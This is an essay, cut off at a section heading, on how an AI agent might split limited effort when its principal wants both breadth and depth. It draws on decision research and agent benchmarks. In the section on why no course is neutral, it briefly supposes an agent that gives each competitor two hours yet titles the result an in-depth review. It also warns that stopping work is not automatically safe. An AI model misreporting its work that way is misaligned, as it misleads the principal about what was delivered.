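# How an AI agent should act when its principal wants both breadth and depth and will not choose

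## What it means to ask for breadth and depth and rank neither

An AI agent is a system that plans and acts with tools over many steps on someone else's behalf. Its principal is the person or body it works for and takes instructions from. Principals often want a piece of work to cover everything and to go deep on everything. When time and money allow only one of these, or some compromise, somebody has to decide how much of each to give up. Sometimes the principal won't decide, and the decision then falls to the agent, whether or not anyone intended that.

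In an invented example, a manager asks an agent to review her company's twenty competitors, "all of them, in depth", by tomorrow. She allows 40 hours of agent work, which fit into one night because several copies of the agent can work in parallel. A thorough review of one competitor takes about eight hours, so twenty would take about 160. The agent points this out and asks which matters more, covering all twenty or going into depth, and she replies "both".

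### Principal, budget and split

The manager is the principal here. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, uses "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It distinguishes principals from people whose interests count but who give no instructions. A colleague who will read the review tomorrow is one of those people. His needs affect what makes a good review, but he cannot settle the tradeoff unless the manager lets him. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for the models behind ChatGPT, usually calls the AI system an "assistant" and uses "agent" for more autonomous deployments.

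The budget is the 40 hours. It could also be a sum of money or a number of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI counts even generating tokens as a side effect of an agent's work, because it can use up the user's time and money.

A split of the 40-hour budget is a list of hours, h₁ to h₂₀, one for each of the twenty competitors, with none below zero and a total of at most 40. Its breadth is the number of competitors that get any time, and its depth is how much time each of those competitors gets. If the agent uses the whole budget and divides it equally among the competitors it covers, breadth times depth equals 40, so doubling one halves the other.

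| Split | Competitors covered | Hours for each |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 20 | 2 |
| Deep | 5 | 8 |
| Mixed | 20 | 5 for five of them, 1 for the other fifteen |

Researchers who study decision making call this the breadth–depth dilemma. *Optimal Allocation of Finite Sampling Capacity in Accumulator Models* defines breadth as how many options to sample and depth as how much to sample each, which is close to the definitions above. Work on AI search agents sometimes uses "depth" differently. *DeepWideSearch* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) names market analysis as work that needs both width and depth, but there depth means reasoning across a chain of linked searches. An agent could follow such a chain to find out who owns a competitor yet spend only a few minutes on that competitor.

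### Why no course is neutral

An agent told to provide both breadth and depth might try to avoid choosing between them by stopping, asking again, or treating all twenty competitors alike. Each of these options has a drawback and favours some outcome.

If the agent stops until the manager ranks her aims and she never does, she will have no review tomorrow, which is the worst result for both breadth and depth. She will then have to decide using only what she already knew, so stopping favours the plan she would have followed anyway. Askell and Carlsmith make the general point that being unhelpful is never trivially safe, and that failing to help usually has a drawback, even when the drawback is worth accepting.

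Asking again does less harm than stopping, but it still has drawbacks. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of long automated tasks, lists three: a question interrupts a person who was doing something else, the work waits for the reply, and too many questions wear down the person's trust. For a manager who has already answered once, the loss of trust may well be the most serious. Waiting also limits what the agent can still do. With a fixed deadline and a fixed number of copies at work, a reply that comes halfway through the night leaves 20 hours, which is too few for the deep split. The agent can't work neutrally while it waits, either, because a quick look at all twenty competitors is a start on breadth and a long look at one is a start on depth.

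Splitting the hours evenly seems fair, but it favours breadth, because each competitor gets only a quarter of the hours that a thorough review takes. In *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions*, Vidal, Soto-Faraco and colleagues (2022) use the example of someone choosing an online food supplier in a new area to show what each extreme gives up. A superficial check of many shops makes it hard to tell which is best, and a close check of a few may miss a much better one. The same applies to the review. Two hours per competitor may be plenty if the manager wants a price list for all twenty. But if she wants to know why one particular rival keeps winning her customers, the even split spends 38 of the 40 hours on other competitors.

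The mixed split still requires a choice, because somebody has to pick the five competitors that get more time. A coin toss would also end in one of the splits. How well each split would serve her depends on what she turns out to want, which takes some working out. But the agent can tell her which split it chose. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to avoid helping with a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why. An agent would be doing this if it spent two hours on each competitor and titled the result "In-depth review of twenty competitors".

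### A missing fact, two readings, a withheld ranking

Instructions can leave an agent short of guidance in different ways, and the remedy depends on which it is.

An instruction is underspecified when it lacks information the agent needs to tell which result is wanted. The manager's instruction would be underspecified if she had written "review our twenty competitors" and forgotten to attach the list. She knows who they are and could supply the names in one short reply. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of whether agents hold back when they should, gives the example of an agent told to send "the patient's record" to an address when nobody has said which patient.

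An ambiguous instruction is complete but can be read in more than one way. "In depth" might mean studying each competitor's accounts closely or buying and trying each competitor's product. The manager has one of these in mind and can say which. Liu and colleagues give the example "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving messages, deleting them or unsubscribing from mailing lists.

In a declined tradeoff, the principal gives a clear instruction but declines to rank its aims. The manager has attached the list, explained what she means by depth, and read that 40 hours is not enough to spend eight on each item. She could choose between breadth and depth but does not, perhaps for good reasons. The agent needs a decision that she may not have made yet, and neither another fact nor a different interpretation of her request would supply it.

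Authors draw these boundaries differently. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) treats ambiguity as a property of language, and calls a request underspecified when the request and its context together don't contain enough information to single out the sequence of actions the user intended. This definition presupposes that the user intended a particular course of action, so it may not fit the manager's request. Nothing in that request singles out a split, but a principal who declines a tradeoff may not have intended one. The narrower use of "underspecified", to mean that a fact is missing, is therefore more useful here.

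Depth comes in degrees and the manager has set no minimum, so every split in the table gives her some of what she asked for and none gives her all of it. Her request would be impossible if she had fixed depth at eight hours per competitor, because that would take 160 hours and the budget is 40. Liu and colleagues call this kind of request conflicting constraints, and they limit the category to requirements that can't be satisfied together under any reading of the user's intent. They expressly exclude the user who insists on "both copies" of something, because that wish is coherent, if unusual. The manager's case lies between conflicting constraints and the "both copies" request. She could remove the tradeoff by extending the deadline or adding hours, and an agent does well to mention this. As long as she leaves the budget alone, the ranking of breadth and depth is still open.

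Asking for both also differs from saying "I don't care". The labelling instructions in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) classify a missing fact, such as an order number, as "epistemic" and an unresolved choice as "aleatoric", even when the user says "I don't care" or "surprise me". Someone who says "surprise me" has handed over the choice and should be content with any reasonable result. The manager has not handed it over so explicitly. She cares about both aims, and either a shallow review or a partial one could disappoint her.

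The closest formal treatment is that of Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*. They separate a missing preference, an unspecified objective and an infeasible request, and they give a rule for when an agent may act without asking. Let F be the set of objectives that the user might have, and let Γ(f) be the set of actions that would be acceptable under objective f, given fixed preferences and constraints. The agent looks for an action that belongs to Γ(f) for every f in F:

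R = ⋂ Γ(f), taken over all f in F

If R contains any actions, the agent should take one of them, because it makes no difference which objective applies. If R is empty but each objective could be met on its own, the agent should ask which one applies. If the constraints rule out every action, the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to them.

The competitor review has two possible objectives. If breadth matters more, only the even split is acceptable, and if depth matters more, only the deep one is. The two sets of acceptable splits do not overlap, so R is empty and, under the rule, the agent should ask. But the agent has already asked, the manager answered "both", and the rule has no further step. Under a looser standard of acceptance, some mixed split might belong to both sets, and the agent could then act. That depends largely on how much shortfall the manager would tolerate,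 which she has not said either.

### What experiments on incomplete instructions can show

Most experiments on agents with incomplete instructions study missing facts. They usually start from a complete task, remove something, and score the agent against the original. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with 48 tasks. In one, the full instruction asks for a precise count of the lines in a file. One altered version asks for a suitable summary instead, and another names the file without saying what to produce. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does much the same with research questions, which are closer to the manager's request. It removes a question's scope (such as a period or place), replaces technical terms with vague ones, or obscures the user's stated preferences, then grades the answers against the complete question.

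This kind of scoring requires a hidden right answer. The manager's request has none, because there is no fuller version in which she ranks her aims, so an agent that picks the deep split has not missed a deleted instruction.

The users in these studies also differ from a principal who will not choose. Liu and colleagues use single-turn tasks, so an agent that asks a question never gets a reply, and Huang and colleagues also leave questions unanswered. When users do reply, they usually supply the missing information. Li and colleagues give feedback after every valid question in the part of their study where the conversation continues. Pu and colleagues use a simulated user that knows which details were removed, answers questions about those, and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgment. *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026), which concerns the mathematical planning of operations,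 includes less helpful users. Some give only part of the facts at first, some quote outdated or conflicting records, and some report that a fact is unavailable. They all withhold facts in some way, and none knows all the facts yet refuses to say which aim comes first.

The results therefore carry over to a declined tradeoff only with care, and some carry over better than others. Whether an agent notices that something is unsettled, and what an interruption costs, depend little on what the person would reply. Estimates of how much a question helps depend on it heavily. Huang and colleagues, for instance, estimate the benefit of asking with the formula

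estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

where C is 1 if the agent asked a question in a given run and 0 if it did not, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the same system's average success on the complete version of the task. A run with a question in it thus gets the score that the system earns when it has all the information. The formula assumes that asking restores everything that was missing, and the authors state this assumption openly. It fails for the manager, whose reply restored nothing about the ranking. Figures of this sort probably overstate what a further question to her would gain.

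### Four responses

An agent in this position has four main responses. It can ask the principal a better question than the one that was answered with "both". It can default to a cautious split of effort between breadth and depth, one that would do tolerably well whichever turns out to matter more. It can state the assumption behind its choice so that the principal can correct it. And it can accept accountability, meaning that the agent and the people who run it can explain the choice afterwards and fix it if it was wrong.

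OpenAI says that when a user's intent is unclear, the model should give a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. When it is unclear how the user would trade off cost, speed and quality, the model should settle this with the user when practical. If doubt remains, it should make reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable across the plausible cases and avoid significant risks that the user has not approved.

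In the competitor review, the agent could use all four in one night. It sends the manager one question she can answer quickly, such as which five competitors worry her most. While it waits, it spends one hour on each competitor, which uses half the budget and leaves several ways to divide the rest. If she doesn't answer, it picks five by a rule it can defend, such as which took the most customers from the company last year, and spends the remaining 20 hours on them. The review opens by telling her which five the agent chose, why it chose them, and that the other fifteen got only one hour each. If she says the next morning that it picked the wrong five, the agent can show her the rule and the hours spent, then start on the right ones.

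## Why a principal declines to choose

When the manager replies "both", the agent learns that she has not ranked breadth and depth, but not why. She may not know yet what she wants, or she may find it hard to compare different ways of dividing the effort between them. She may think the question isn't worth her time, want someone else to take the blame for a poor choice, or believe that the agent can do both. The right response depends on the reason. For example, a sample of the work could help a manager who doesn't know what she wants, but it would take up more time for one who already thinks the question isn't worth it.

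### No single reason fits everyone

In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants knew each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. In the first study, 62 participants could pick a patient or flip a coin, while 60 others had to pick. Each answered 15 questions.

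If people flip a coin only when they see the patients as equals, the free choices should predict the forced ones. In the group that had to pick, the more popular patient of each pair got 83% of the votes. In the group that could flip a coin, that share was 89% when the researchers ignored the flips, and 77% when they counted each flip as half a vote for each patient. Both gaps were statistically significant, so neither method predicted the forced choices. An agent that takes "both" to mean "either will do" similarly assumes that its principal sees the options as equals.

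The second study tested five explanations on 106 people who had flipped a coin at least once in 40 choices. In each model, a person has a score S for each possible response and gives response r with probability

p(r) = e^S(r) / (e^S(0) + e^S(1) + e^S(2))

where 1 and 2 are the two patients and 0 is the coin. The models differ in how they set the scores. In the simplest, S(1) is how much more the person values giving the kidney to patient 1 than to patient 2, S(2) is the reverse, and S(0) is a fixed threshold. The coin then becomes likely when the two values are close.

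This near-tie model fitted best for 29 of the 106 people. For 22, the best fit was a model in which people flip when both patients seem deserving; for 11, it was one in which they flip when the patients are far apart in value; and for 8, it was one in which they flip when neither seems deserving. A neural network, which offers no explanation, fitted best for 30 people, and two standard baselines fitted best for the other 6.

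In the fifth model, people flip a coin unless one patient is better on every feature. This model is the closest to a manager torn between breadth and depth, but it was not the best fit for anyone, although McElfresh and colleagues note that there are other ways to model such a conflict. Allocating a kidney is also very different from commissioning a market review. The finding most likely to carry over is that different people decline the same choice for different reasons.

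### She does not yet know what she wants

The manager may have no ranking to report. Shafir (2003) argues in *Context, conflict, weights, and identities* that people construct their preferences while making a decision, and that details of the situation affect the result. If so, a formal model in which she has a fixed ranking but withholds it would describe her badly.

*Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) reviews an experiment in which 170 people read about a custody case. One parent was average in every respect. The other had a very close relationship with the child and a good income, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. Half the participants said which parent should get custody, and 64% chose the second. The other half said which parent should be denied custody, and 55% chose that same parent. If the wording of the question didn't affect people's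 preferences, the two figures should add up to about 100%, but they add up to 119%. Similarly, if the agent asked the manager which competitors deserve a close look and then which ones it could drop, a rival with great strengths and glaring weaknesses might appear in both answers.

Practice seems to help people choose. Dhar (1997) found that people hesitated more to commit when the options were similarly attractive, and that this effect weakened significantly once they had practised trading the options off against money. The agent could give the manager similar practice by reviewing one competitor for eight hours, saving a copy of the draft after two, and showing her both versions. This would use a fifth of the budget, but it would let her compare two actual documents rather than the words "breadth" and "depth".

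### She finds the options hard to compare

In *Choice under Conflict* (1992), Tversky and Shafir proposed that people are more likely to put off a decision when each option is better than the others in some way. In one of their studies, students imagined passing a shop with a one-day sale on CD players.

| Players on offer | Students | Would wait |
|---|---|---|
| A popular Sony at $99 | 121 | 34% |
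| The same Sony, and a top Aiwa at $169 | 124 | 46% |
| The same Sony, and an inferior Aiwa at $105 | 62 | 24% |

Someone who picks the most valuable option should not become more willing to wait when a second good player is available. People might have taken the second player as a sign that better deals were easy to find, so Tversky and Shafir also ran a test with real rewards and no option to wait. They promised 80 students $1.50 each, then offered half of them a metal pen instead. In that half, 75% took the pen. The other half could swap the money for either the metal pen or a pair of plastic pens, and only 47% took either prize.

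Later work casts doubt on these results. Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023), in *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, reanalysed published data and ran 40 replications with 26,703 participants in all. They concluded that research has yet to establish a robust link between conflict and putting off a choice. Simonson also co-wrote the 1993 review. The newer evidence deserves more weight because the original groups were so small. An agent therefore shouldn't assume that the manager declined because the tradeoff was hard, or that she would choose if it offered her fewer splits.

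Philosophers instead attribute the difficulty to the options themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, by Andersson and Hsieh (2025), describes Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either, because a slightly better legal career would still not be clearly preferable to the musical one. Raz calls such options incommensurable.

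This is based on the small-improvement argument. Suppose all that matters is how useful the review is to the manager. Let A be the deep split, B the even split, and A+ the deep split with a sixth thorough review added using no extra resources.

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ would then be better than B, which contradicts step 3. So A and B are not equally good.
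5. A is therefore not better than B, not worse, and not equally good.

Raz concludes that such options can't be ranked, but that choosing either is justified because there are good reasons for both. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues instead that they are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls "on a par". She compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity. Mozart is easy to compare with a very bad sculptor, and a series of small improvements leads from that sculptor to Michelangelo. No small improvement should make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too, even though neither is more creative and they are not exactly equal.

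One reply to the small-improvement argument is that one option is better, or the two are equal, and the person just doesn't know which. Ruth Chang (2017) responds in *Hard Choices* with the example of choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie. You are the authority on which tastes better to you, and you may find that neither does, even after someone adds whipped cream to the pie. This response is less convincing for the competitor review, because the manager is not the authority on how useful each split will be. That depends partly on what her competitors are doing, so ignorance may well explain her difficulty.

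Another reply is that "better than" may be vague, as "bald" is, and have borderline cases, so that it is neither true nor false that the deep split is better. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, holds that the argument fails to distinguish this kind of indeterminacy from real incomparability. Chang objects that if the matter were indeterminate, it would be rational to settle it arbitrarily, and hard choices would not be hard. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, criticizes the argument because someone could insist that A must be better than, worse than or equal to B, and instead give up the transitivity that step 4 relies on.

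The agent can act without settling this debate. If the manager doesn't know enough to compare the splits, facts about her competitors could help her choose. If the splits are on a par, or "better" is vague, more facts won't help. Chang thinks a person can then commit to one option, which gives her a new reason to choose it, or drift into one without committing. The agent cannot make that commitment for the manager, but it can show her the splits side by side and ask which she is willing to commit to. If she still has no answer, the agent should pick one that she can easily change later.

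### Thinking it through costs more than she expects to gain

A busy manager might reasonably decide that ranking her aims isn't worth ten minutes. Or she may have meant to rank them but run out of time. According to Medical Xpress (2016), the psychologist Sudeep Bhatia explains some findings on deferral with a model in which people defer any choice they haven't made by a certain point.

*Decision importance as a cue for deferral* reports seven experiments in which people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when waiting cost them money and brought no material benefit. These results give little support to the idea that people decline mainly to save effort, because they would then be quickest to decline unimportant choices.

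Steffel and Williams, in *Delegating Decisions* (2017), asked 815 adults to imagine choosing a new doctor, with the option of letting their current doctor choose. When each candidate was better on one important feature, 44% handed over the choice, compared with 29% when one candidate was better on both. Making the choice binding for a year did not reliably change how many people handed it over. But it raised their ratings of the decision's importance only from 4.56 to 4.93 on a seven-point scale, so this was a weak test of whether importance affects delegation.

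How the agent describes the tradeoff may matter more. In another of their experiments, 296 students read about treatment options for a neck injury. Among those who read them in medical jargon, 38% asked the doctor to choose, compared with 20% of those who read them in plain language. The jargon group also remembered less. A message about token budgets and parallel copies could have a similar effect on the manager, whereas she could read "Five in depth, or all twenty briefly?" in a few seconds.

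### She wants someone else to carry the blame or regret

People also hand over choices to avoid responsibility for the result. Steffel, Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham studied this in 2016 with choices about business, hotels and meals. According to Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’*, people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when choosing for someone else. ScienceBlog reports that participants in a hotel-booking experiment delegated more when the booking was for their boss and the boss would know who had made it. They still delegated more for a boss than for themselves when the boss would never know, so fear of blame was only part of the motive. The manager is in a similar position if her own superiors will rely on the review.

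Regret matters in personal choices too. Steffel and Williams let 366 students choose one of two pairs of free earphones or leave the choice to the experimenter. When the pairs were nearly alike, 28% left it to the experimenter, compared with 11% when they were clearly different. In a pilot study, 196 people imagined getting an ice cream they disliked. They rated their own responsibility at 5.91 out of 7 if they had chosen the flavour and 4.52 if the server had.

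The delegates in these studies were all human. Steffel and her colleagues found in 2016 that people delegated only to someone with the authority to take responsibility, and a manager may doubt that an AI agent can take it. Bartling and Fischbacher showed in laboratory experiments that delegating can shift responsibility, but they did not test who gets blamed for an AI agent's choice.

If this is the manager's reason, asking her again to rank her aims pushes her to do what she wants to avoid. The agent can instead offer to make the choice and take responsibility for it. Steffel and Williams found that people facing a difficult decision were less likely to choose nothing when they could delegate it. If she accepts, the agent also has clearer permission to choose than her answer of "both" gave it.

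### She believes the agent can do both

The manager has read that twenty thorough reviews would take 160 hours, but she may not believe it. She may think the estimate is cautious, or that an AI system can work faster.

The nearest evidence concerns shoppers. *Opportunity Cost Neglect* argues that people often overlook what else they could buy with the same money unless someone points it out. It describes how one of its authors was unable to choose between a $1,000 stereo and a $700 one, and the salesman asked whether he would rather have the $1,000 stereo, or the $700 one and $300 worth of CDs. The agent can likewise tell the manager that a thorough review of one competitor would use the time needed for a two-hour look at four.

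She may also be right that she doesn't have to choose. The agent's figure of eight hours per review is an estimate, and finishing one review would test it. If that review takes two hours, she can have all twenty in depth within the budget.

### Signs and responses

The signs in this table are based on judgement, since none of these experiments tested whether an agent can tell the reasons apart. The manager may also have several reasons at once. A sensible first step is to restate what each split would leave out. It takes one sentence and may correct a mistaken belief that she can have both.

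| Reason | Likely sign | Response that fits | Basis for the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| She does not yet know what she wants | Her answers change with the wording of the question | Show her a short and a long review of one competitor | Evidence: Dhar found that practice with tradeoffs helped |
| She finds the options hard to compare | She gives good reasons for each split, and a small improvement to one doesn't settle it | Supply any missing facts, then ask which split she will stand behind | Judgement, drawing on a disputed philosophical argument |
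| Thinking it through costs too much | Her replies are brief or late and don't mention the tradeoff | Ask one short question in plain words, or none | Mostly judgement; Steffel and Williams give some support for plain wording |
| She wants someone else to carry the blame or regret | She asks what the agent recommends, or mentions who will read the review | Offer to choose and to record that the agent chose | Evidence from human delegates; judgement for AI agents |
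| She believes the agent can do both | She questions the estimate or repeats the full request | State what each hour displaces, and test the estimate on one review | Judgement, with an anecdote in support |

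## Working out what each split of effort would deliver

The manager who thinks the agent can do both may be right, so the agent should check its calculations before asking her anything more. Its estimate of eight hours per review is the figure most likely to be wrong, because the manager fixed the other two, the twenty competitors and the 40 hours.

### Testing whether the conflict is real

The agent should do its trial review on a competitor that most splits would cover in depth, so that the hours aren't wasted, and note what each hour adds. If the eighth hour is still productive, breadth and depth do conflict. A listed company with published accounts may be quicker to study than a private one, so a short second trial on a different kind of firm is probably worth the time.

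The estimate may also be too high because the reviews overlap. Twenty separate reviews might each search for market-share figures that are all in one industry report. *WebSwarm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system that checks for such overlap. Before the system divides a search among several agents, one agent checks whether the information is on a few pages or scattered across many. Removing this step barely changed accuracy, but it raised the average number of searches and page visits from 137 to 240 on one set of tasks and from 204 to 331 on another.

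If ten hours on shared sources replaced five of the eight hours each competitor needs, the whole job would take 10 + 20 × 3 = 70 hours. That is still more than 40, but the agent would be asking the manager about a much smaller shortfall.

### How quickly extra effort stops paying

Each further hour on the same competitor usually adds less than the one before, a pattern economists call diminishing returns. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reports this pattern in an agent that answered questions from a database of linked facts, with a limit of 10 to 50 tool calls (single actions, such as a search) per question. Accuracy rose steeply between 10 and 30 calls and then levelled off. With 10 calls, the agent ran out before it could answer on 118 of the 258 questions in the larger set. With 30, it ran out on 11.

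The point where returns level off varies between tasks and models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than testers normally allow. Going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points on a set of medical questions, while going from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 points on a set of hard mathematics problems. On the mathematics problems, the two oldest models levelled off early and later ones generally kept improving. *DeepStress* (2026) reports that several search agents stopped improving after a few tool calls, while models set to reason at length kept improving. An estimate from another task or an older model is therefore a poor guide, which is another reason to run the trial review.

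The best split also depends on the shape of the curve. If all twenty competitors matter equally and each hour spent on one adds less than the last, moving an hour from a well-studied competitor to a neglected one always helps, so an even split is best. Concentrating the hours is better if a few competitors matter much more than the rest, or if the early hours achieve little until the agent reaches some threshold, such as having read enough of a firm's accounts to explain its prices. A manager who cares most about depth probably believes one of these is true.

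### The frontier and the payoff table

Some splits are wasteful. If a thorough review takes eight hours, spending 20 hours on each of two competitors covers fewer of them than the deep split and teaches the manager little more about either. The agent can drop that split without knowing her priorities. The remaining splits form a frontier, along which the agent can gain breadth only by giving up depth, or the reverse.

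The table below gives invented scores for three splits. "Wide" and "narrow" are the even and deep splits described earlier. Each split has two scores from 0 to 100, showing how well the review would serve the manager if breadth turned out to be what matters and if depth did.

| Split | Hours | Score if breadth matters | Score if depth matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide: 20 firms, 2 hours each | 20 × 2 = 40 | 90 | 30 |
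| Narrow: 5 firms, 8 hours each | 5 × 8 = 40 | 20 | 90 |
| Mixed: 1 hour on all 20, then 4 more on 5 | 20 × 1 + 5 × 4 = 40 | 70 | 65 |

All three are on the frontier, since none beats another in both columns. Moving from wide to mixed loses 20 points of breadth and gains 35 of depth. Moving from mixed to narrow loses another 50 points of breadth and gains only 25 of depth.

The mixed split also beats a coin toss between the other two, which would score (90 + 20) / 2 = 55 on average if breadth matters and (30 + 90) / 2 = 60 if depth does. This advantage comes from diminishing returns: the first hour on a competitor adds a lot, and so do the first five. If one hour taught the agent almost nothing, the mixed split might score 50 and 45, and the coin toss would beat it in both columns. To get real figures, the agent can judge the trial review as it stood after one, two, five and eight hours.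 To choose a row, it also needs a rule, such as avoiding the largest possible disappointment.

An agent may also favour breadth or depth out of habit. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan et al., 2026) scored reports by 16 research agents on both, by checking which links each report covered in topic trees built from Wikipedia. The breadth score weights every main branch equally, while the depth score gives more weight to the branches a report develops furthest. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, scored 53% on breadth and 62% on depth. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research came third on depth but eleventh on breadth. If it were given the competitor review, it might favour depth even though nobody had chosen that split.

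An agent can sometimes improve both breadth and depth by working better, before it has to trade one for the other. One model, Qwen3.8 Max, scored 16 points higher on breadth and 6 points higher on depth with the researchers' own search set-up than with its maker's web search. Part of that gain may not carry over to other work, because the researchers' set-up searched only Wikipedia, which was also the source of the marking criteria.

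### A model of the breadth–depth dilemma

*Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma* (Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2020) works out the best split of effort for a simplified problem.

1. There are many options, each with its own unknown chance of success. The decision maker knows only how these chances are distributed overall.
2. The decision maker has C samples. Each sample tests one option once and comes out as a success or a failure.
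3. The decision maker allocates all C samples before seeing any result.
4. After seeing the results, the decision maker picks the option that now looks best. The payoff is that option's expected chance of success.

Suppose every chance of success between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the decision maker tests M options L times each, so that M × L = C. The expected payoff is then

U = 1 − [1^M + 2^M + … + (L+1)^M] / [(L+1)^M × (L+2)]

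Putting numbers into this formula gives the following.

| Samples | Split | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 options, once each | 0.65 |
| 4 | 2 options, twice each | 0.61 |
| 4 | 1 option, 4 times | 0.50 |
| 40 | 20 options, twice each | 0.75 |
| 40 | 8 options, 5 times each | 0.82 |
| 40 | 5 options, 8 times each | 0.80 |
| 100 | 100 options, once each | 0.67 |
| 100 | 10 options, 10 times each | 0.87 |
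| 100 | 2 options, 50 times each | 0.66 |

With up to about five samples, the best even split is the broadest one, with each option tested once. Above that, the best number of options grows roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so 100 times as many samples raises it only about tenfold. Testing 100 options once each does badly because about half of them succeed, and the results don't show which of those is best.

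The best allocation switches away from pure breadth at about three samples when good options are common and about ten when they are rare. At large budgets, it also includes more breadth when good options are rare. The square-root rule is a good shortcut that loses at most about 10% of the payoff compared with the best possible allocation. People seem to behave similarly. *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation* summarises experiments in which people adjusted their search to the budget and the quality of the options in much the same way as the model's best allocation.

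If the manager wanted to find the one competitor most worth buying, and an hour of research worked like a sample, the model would suggest about eight competitors for five hours each. Her actual request breaks several of its assumptions:

- The model rewards finding one good option, and the options it ignores cost nothing. The manager wants to learn about all twenty. Similarly, an agent told to repair twenty faulty modules in a program gains little from finding the best one, because the program may need them all.
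- All the options look alike at the start. An agent usually knows something about which competitors matter, and Moreno-Bote and colleagues note that such knowledge is a reason to look at fewer.
- Each sample is a separate test of a single option. In research, a fact about one firm often explains another, and half-reading a set of accounts may be worth nothing. In coding, a change to one module can break the next.
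- The allocation is final. An agent can change course after every hour.

The researchers partly relaxed the last assumption by letting the decision maker sample in waves and spend each later wave on the options that had done best so far. The best plan then started broad and narrowed down, and it covered more options than the one-shot plan. The mixed split has the same form if the agent uses the first 20 hours to choose which five competitors to revisit.

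Research also tends to open new questions as it goes, which changes the answer again. *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* extends the model to decision trees, where each choice leads to further choices. The best policy in most conditions was to go deep, usually following just two branches at each step. Breadth was better only when the budget was small and good outcomes were rare. The model gives an agent reason to distrust both extremes once the budget is more than a handful of samples, and to look widely first when the agent can adjust later. But its answer depends too much on the conditions to supply the scores in the payoff table.

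### Whether more agents or computing power would help

Running more copies of the agent finishes the 40 hours of work sooner but doesn't add hours. A larger budget does, and with 160 hours the manager could have twenty thorough reviews. Researchers have begun to measure whether extra agents and computing power have this effect in practice.

Researchers have tested wide search separately from deep search. In *WideSearch* (2025), an agent fills in a table of facts about many similar things, such as a price list for all twenty competitors. Deep search means finding one obscure answer through a chain of clues. *DeepWideSearch* combines the two, and when Lan and colleagues introduced it in 2025, the agents they tested completed only 2.39% of its tasks on average.

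Teams of agents do better than single ones. Song and colleagues compared a single agent with teams built on the same model, GLM-4.5. Their full system decides whether to search widely or deeply for each part of a task, and they also tested versions limited to one of the two.

| Set-up | Deep search: correct answers | Wide search: cell score | Both combined: cell score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50.5% | 64.6 | 46.6 |
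| Team, wide only | 63.0% | 72.0 | 55.9 |
| Team, deep only | 67.5% | 69.9 | 54.5 |
| Team, choosing for each part | 68.0% | 74.4 | 58.4 |

The cell score, out of 100, falls when cells in the table are wrong or missing. Teamwork raised both breadth and depth, and choosing an approach for each part of the task beat either fixed approach. But the team made more model calls and web requests than the single agent, so it effectively had a larger budget. It got the whole table right in only 6.6% of the combined tasks, compared with 4% for the single agent. GLM-4.5 dates from 2025, and stronger models may well do better.

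Two other projects found gains from working in parallel. In *WideSeek-R1* (2026), giving one agent more turns soon stopped helping, but adding parallel subagents then raised the score. *W&D* (2026) reports that a research agent found answers in fewer turns when it made several tool calls at once. Both results suggest that an agent that has stopped gaining from depth should put its remaining effort into breadth.

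Experiments that hold the total budget fixed give more mixed results. They compare one long attempt at a problem with several short ones, so "width" here means repeated tries at the same problem, not more competitors. In *Frontier-Eng* (2026), which sets engineering design tasks, a single run of 256 steps did best, and splitting the steps over 16 runs cut the score by 9%. McFadyen and colleagues found the reverse on all five of their main benchmarks. Ten short attempts raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on expert-knowledge questions, though only from 67% to 70% on a set of software tasks. Those figures count a problem as solved if any of the ten attempts was right, but a manager with ten conflicting reviews would still have to work out which one to believe. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) found that no division of a fixed budget was best for every model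 and problem, and that longer runs helped mainly when the line of work was already promising.

More computing power therefore moves the frontier outwards, and it removes the conflict when the budget covers every item up to the point where returns level off. A newer model can move that point. If it keeps finding useful things for 20 hours per competitor, the full job grows from 160 hours to 400. A bigger budget may also lead the manager to add her suppliers to the list.

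### When the reader's time is the limit

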